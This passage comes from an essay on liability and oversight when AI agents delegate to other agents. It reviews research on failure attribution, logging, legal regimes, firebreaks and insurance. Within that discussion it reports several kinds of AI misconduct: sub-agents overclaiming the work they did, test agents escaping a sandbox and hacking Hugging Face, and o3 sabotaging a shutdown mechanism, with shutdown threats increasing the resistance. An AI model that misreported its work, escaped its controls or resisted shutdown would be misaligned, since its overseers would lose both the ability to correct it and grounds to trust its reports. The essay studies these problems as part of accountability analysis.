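The three best models lost an average of 25 percent of the content. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 96.8 percent after two edits and 80.9 percent after 20. If every pair of edits had lost the same share, about 72 percent (0.968^10) would have remained after 20 edits. The simple formula for control loss therefore overestimates the loss here, perhaps because edits damage the most fragile parts of a document first.

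Most models preserved Python code almost perfectly, and newer models may also preserve other documents better than these did. Laban and colleagues found that models made a few severe mistakes rather than many small ones, so the errors that remain can be hard to notice. Comparing the final document with the original would reveal them, but a user who delegates to save time may not make the comparison.

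Sub-agents can also inherit outdated information. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) reports that every model tested tended to follow an outdated note when no corrected one came with it. Dividing the work does not necessarily improve the answer either. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), agents that could choose whether to delegate search tasks were less accurate than a single agent in 22 of 32 comparisons and more accurate in 7.

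Reports back to the top can also mislead. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed documents with or without sub-agents. The models read more when they used sub-agents, but when they had not finished, their reports could still mislead readers about what they had covered. Investors in mortgage bonds had a similar problem when prospectuses left out how few loans Clayton had checked.

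### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Even with a complete log, it can be hard to tell which agent was at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 agent systems. In each log, three experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They spent 84 hours on this and were initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers. The best automated methods named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the exact step only 14.2 percent of the time.

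Better records make it easier to trace a failure to its source. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, studied 220 failures using logs that included what each agent had received as well as what it wrote. With these logs, an automated method identified the agent at fault 65.9 percent of the time and the step where it went wrong 30.3 percent of the time. Without the inputs and background information about the system, those figures fell to about 54 and 17 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that all the methods it compares are still much better at identifying the agent than the step.

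The right answer also depends on who had a duty to catch the mistake. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the first agent caused the failure because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. This disagreement is about who should answer for the result, so a more accurate method can't settle it.

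*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a log records responsibility. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions that an auditor can trace back to whoever started the chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the auditor can identify, starting with the one that acted and stopping at the first gap.

Suppose a user instructs an agent, the agent instructs a sub-agent, and the sub-agent sends ten emails with an email tool. The log links six of the emails to the tool, both agents and the user, but links the other four only to the tool. Attribution completeness is 60 percent, and average chain depth is (6 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 2.8 out of a possible 4. An email logged with the tool and the user but neither agent has a depth of only 1, because the auditor can't show how the tool and the user are connected.

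A log can easily record only the last party in a chain. Nian and colleagues' monitoring tool checks and records each action with a typical delay of about 8 milliseconds, but it identifies the party that acted more reliably than those above it in the chain. New Zealand's company register had the same weakness in the case of SP Trading.

They also tested what an auditor can recover when logs are missing, by hiding a statistical pattern in each agent's writing. With all names removed, this method identified the right agent 22 to 24 percent of the time, compared with at most 4 percent for other methods. All of this evidence comes from their own tools, and they have not yet audited a working system from start to finish. Calculating either measure also requires knowing the true chain, which researchers know in a test but an investigator may not.

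### One operator and few links

The agents in these experiments mostly worked for one operator, so they had little reason to hide faults from one another. But Simco and Walmart's supplier each had its own profits to protect. Agents working for competing companies might conceal information or pass costs along in ways that these teams did not.

Most of the teams also had only one level of delegation. Some systems enforce this limit. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), for example, sub-agents can't delegate further, and the main agent can't see their intermediate work. Srinivasan and colleagues included a consulting team in which a partner delegated through four managers, but they did not add links one at a time, so their experiments can't show whether a chain of ten agents is less safe than a chain of five.

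They tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic supported the research. Shen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, also relied mainly on its models. Other developers train their models differently, so teams of those models may have larger gaps or none.

The size of the gap also depends on how much the goals conflict. With a budget of $2,000 per patient instead of $1,000, the sepsis software could have treated 42 of the 100 patients, and a team might have met both goals without anyone taking charge of safety.

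## Whether the remedies carry over to AI agents

A company that runs a team of AI agents can put one of them in charge of safety, but nobody has that authority over agents that belong to several firms. Those agents have to be controlled through contracts and laws, as garment factories and mortgage lenders were. The remedies that helped in those industries depended on conditions that may not hold when software delegates the work.

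### Finding someone who can pay

Making the party at the top of a chain pay worked when victims could find that party and it had money, as with New York's jobbers and the brands in the Bangladesh Accord. In a chain of AI agents, the party at the top may be a shop owner with a cheap monthly subscription, while most of the money belongs to the companies that supply the models. Under a rule copied from the garment industry, the shop owner could owe victims $1 million and be unable to pay most of it.

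Shavell's theory suggests looking instead for a party that has assets at stake and can control what the others do, but there may be no such party. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the task but may not know about the weaknesses. The firms in between, which adapt the model to a particular job, are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible, but give each other firm duties that match its knowledge and control.

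The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues instead that regulation works best when the single party most able to prevent a harm is responsible for all of it, regardless of fault. Under its proposal, anyone who deploys an AI model would be liable for the model's actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Theory gives this some support, since firms that share the damages each have too little reason to be careful.

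The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of ordinary negligence law for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. The choice between negligence and a no-fault rule matters most when an agent causes harm that its developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Negligence law leaves that loss with the victims, while a no-fault rule shifts it to the developer.

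Victims may not need to know how a model works to prove carelessness. Law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. Lior thinks developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy the models may deserve a share.

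### New laws in California and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies even to a company that had little insight into a vendor's AI tool, as JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out.

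In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes this case and reports no example of this defence succeeding.

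Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text lets defendants argue about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was at fault. A firm in a chain can no longer defend itself by saying that its AI acted alone, but it can still argue that another firm in the chain was responsible.

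The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that a product was defective and injured them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. If several companies are liable, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can also pursue the importer.

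However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data. A business can't use it to recover money its agent paid on a fake invoice. A breach of privacy alone doesn't count either, so patients who receive advertisements because a sub-agent copied their addresses from a forum would need to claim under a different law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

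In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI responds that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

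This case is easier than most involving chains, because the same company developed the models, ran the agents and has money, so a judge won't have to decide which of several firms should pay. But the dispute over foreseeability could matter for longer chains too, since AB 316 leaves that defence open. If the state wins on this point, other companies that deploy similar agents will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

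The penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the total would be roughly $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The state also wants a court order against the practices it considers unfair, and that order could cost OpenAI far more. A nonprofit has filed a separate suit over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

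### Liability firebreaks

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes assigning liability before anything goes wrong. Each agent would answer to the one that hired it for everything done further down the chain, and could then seek compensation from its own subcontractor. Because a user can't be expected to audit an agent many links away, the paper suggests liability firebreaks, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human user for fresh authority. An irreversible action, such as deleting a database, would need a stricter firebreak than drafting an email.

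The first option works only if the firm behind the agent has enough money to cover the harm. A firm with $20,000 can promise to cover $1 million of harm as easily as New Century promised to buy back bad loans. Someone therefore needs to check that whoever accepts liability at a firebreak can pay.

The second option depends on human attention. If a task produces 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to consider properly, answering them takes nearly seven hours. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests will approve them without thinking. They also want to avoid creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person without real control is there only to absorb the blame. They propose interrupting people only when a step is critical or uncertain. But the agent itself may judge which steps are critical, and warnings can weaken as agents pass them on.

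Competition could also weaken firebreaks, because an agent that skips expensive checks can offer a lower price. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for mandatory checks on tasks such as making payments and handling health data.

### Bonds and insurance

A company that packages loans can keep 5 percent of the risk because it has capital. An AI agent has none, so any stake has to come from the firm that runs it or from an insurer.

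Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent post a bond before it starts work. The agent gets the money back unless whoever hired it challenges the result within a set period and posts a matching bond. If an automatic procedure can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. The bond works well for mistakes the customer notices quickly, such as a badly translated contract. It does less for a stranger who discovers a year later that their medical records were leaked. After the period ends, the only penalty in this scheme is a worse reputation, which the firm running the agent might escape by giving it a new identity.

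Compulsory insurance would also cover strangers. Shavell warned that insurance can make firms careless if the insurer can't observe their precautions. An AI agent is easier to check, because insurers can run it through thousands of test tasks before setting a price, which they could never do with a factory manager. The tests would have to include the other agents it works with, since an agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team.

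But many agents run on the same few models and could fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of causing $1 million of harm. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the firms fail independently, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If they can only fail together, because of a hidden fault in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in most years but owes $1 billion one year in a hundred. Investors in mortgage securities underestimated a similar risk when they assumed that house prices wouldn't fall everywhere at once.

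### Records that someone else can check

Logs are easy to keep, and agents can sign their messages with a digital key. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent that hires another should pass signed statements about the work up the chain, along with the finished product.

A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. If firm B signs a statement that it checked firm C's work, firm A knows only that B says so. Britain's unchecked register of company owners and the forms that factories emailed to the Alliance in Bangladesh had the same weakness.

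Random repeat measurements helped keep auditors honest in Gujarat, and repeating work is often much cheaper with software. If a sub-agent fakes 10 of 100 tasks and an independent checker redoes 20 at random, the checker has about a 90 percent chance of redoing at least one fake. This works for tasks with a verifiable result, such as adding up invoices, but whether an agent treated a customer fairly is harder to check.

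Financial independence may not be enough for an AI checker, because one that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may miss the same mistakes.

Detailed logs may also do little for victims, because the company under investigation may be the only one able to read them. California's law on the most advanced AI models did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The state alleges that when it demanded information, OpenAI sent mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative.

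### Companies run by software

Ownership registers are built on the assumption that there is a human being behind every company. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that existing law allows a company without one. Someone forms a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its last member. A company without members would normally have to dissolve, but Bayern argues that the agreement can override this rule.

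According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, has called for a ban on companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also worried that such companies would move wherever they were regulated least, a choice that formation agents already offer their customers.

Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws recognizing organizations governed by software. An AI agent reportedly formed a US company in May 2026, and a proposal on AI-run companies followed in Delaware in July.

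Arbel and colleagues would allow AI-run companies but require human owners. Their "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, could own property, sign contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100 or to read certain files. A bank or supplier could check each permission against the registry in a fraction of a second.

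Anything an agent did with an A-corp's credentials would legally count as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not say that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, whereas Walmart could say that it had never authorized Tazreen. But if one A-corp hired another, the two would still be separate companies that could blame each other.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to make AI agents register before doing important business, and to make companies check the registration of the agents they deal with. They don't expect companies to adopt this system voluntarily. A business that profits from anonymous customers may prefer not to ask who they are, and a pedestrian hit by a self-driving vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials.

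A registry might still record the wrong person, since someone could pay a nominee like Lu Zhang of SP Trading to own an A-corp. The United States has also just stopped requiring most companies to report their owners, so winning political support for a registry may be harder than building one.

### One million dollars of harm

Suppose a clinic asks an agent run by firm A to move its patients' records to a new system. A's agent hires firm B's agent, which hires firm C's. C's agent accidentally puts the records online, and criminals use them to steal $1 million from the patients. The clinic has $300,000, A has $50 million, B has $400,000 and C has $20,000. The table ignores legal costs.

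| Rule | Who pays | Patients receive |
|---|---|---|
| Only the firm whose agent did the damage is liable | C | $20,000 |
| Careless firms are liable, and only C was careless | C | $20,000 |
| The clinic is liable because it started the task | Clinic | $300,000 |
| Each firm can pass liability down but must keep 5 percent | A and B pay $50,000 each, C pays $20,000 | $120,000 |
| B accepts full liability at a firebreak | B, with $20,000 recovered from C | $420,000 |
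| A accepts full liability at a firebreak | A | $1 million |
| Patients can collect everything from any firm in the chain | A, which can recover up to $420,000 from B and C | $1 million |
| C must have $1 million of insurance | C's insurer | $1 million |

The clinic is at the top of this chain, but making it liable leaves most of the loss with the patients. The rules that compensate them in full make either A or an insurer pay. They also give whoever would pay a reason to ask beforehand how C protects medical records.

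AB 316 would stop all three firms from blaming an autonomous AI, but if only C was careless, the patients would still get $20,000. If they proved that A was also careless, they might be able to collect from A's $50 million. The EU directive wouldn't help in this case, because the patients' losses are purely financial.

The no-fault rule in the forum post is ambiguous about who is liable. C deployed the agent that exposed the records, so a narrow reading makes only C liable. A broader reading would count hiring a careless agent as an act of A's and B's agents, making A and B liable too. A legislature that wanted to protect the patients would have to write the broader reading into the law, as California did for clothing brands.

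A bond would add little on its own because C can't post more than the $20,000 it has, though posting it would at least stop C from spending the money. If C were an A-corp, the patients would know whom to sue, but its owners' liability would normally be limited to what they had put in. Arbel and colleagues point out that courts can make owners pay personally if a company has far too little money for its business. They also expect cautious customers to avoid such companies, but that wouldn't protect the patients, who never chose C.

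### If nobody owns the last firm

If C's founder resigned and left a program in charge, the payments in the table would stay the same, because none of them came from C's owner. But the patients would lose other protections. There would be no owner to list in a register, nobody at C for prosecutors to charge, and nobody to hold personally liable for running a company with too little money.

The difference is larger if C once had money. Suppose C had $500,000 and moved $480,000 out the week after the leak. If the money went to a human owner, a court could order the owner to return it and could imprison them for hiding it. If the program sent it to another company without owners, the patients would have to trace it from company to company, and might find no person to question at the end.

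Holding A liable still works, and so does insurance, if an insurer will cover a company that nobody owns. A bond also works because someone else holds the money. An independent checker can still test C's agent if A requires this before hiring the agent. So it is safer to rely on other parties than on the ownerless company itself.

If A has no owner either, the remedy works only if a court can reach A's $50 million before the software moves it. Banks then become the most important gatekeepers, because they can freeze an account or decline to open one. They also ask who owns a company, which makes it harder for an ownerless company to open an account honestly, though it could pay a nominee to pose as its owner, as money launderers do.

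### Where the comparison breaks down

People in these chains respond to the threat of losing money or going to prison. It is less clear that an AI agent would. Arbel and colleagues argue that holding people responsible will not be enough, because users can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. They compare holding only people responsible to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by an employee but could not punish the employee.

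They argue that agents don't need feelings to respond to penalties. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goal, so a fine makes success less likely, and a competent agent should avoid behaviour that leads to fines. A-corps that hand control to reckless agents would lose their resources and disappear. But firms with little to lose can also do well in risky businesses, and an A-corp with few assets might do the same.

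Some evidence suggests that models react to threats, but it isn't reassuring. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3, an older model, sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers told models that they would never run again if shut down, those that had already resisted shutdown did so more often. The threat of a penalty might make an agent behave better, but it might also lead the agent to interfere with whoever imposes the penalty. Warning agents that they would answer for their sub-agents has also had mixed results. None of these experiments tested whether the threat of fines makes agents obey the law.

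Copying makes punishment harder still. If a court shuts down C, a copy of the same agent can start work in a new company the next day. Arbel and colleagues reply that a copy also needs money, computing power and valid credentials, so it can't do much without an A-corp of its own. This constrains copies only if forming a new A-corp is expensive or slow, which buying a shell company is not. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would make starting again more expensive.

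In other ways, AI agents are easier to control than people. An investigator with access to C's agent can give it the same task 1,000 times, change one instruction and count how often the records leak. Nobody could rerun the morning of the Rana Plaza collapse to see whether a different instruction would have kept the workers out. A developer that finds the cause of a leak can retrain the model and update every copy it hosts. For these agents, a court order to fix the model may prevent more harm than fining C.

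But the developer can't update copies it doesn't control. Some companies let anyone download their models, and users have removed the safeguards from at least one of them. If C runs such a copy on its own computers, a court can order C to replace it, but someone first has to find C.
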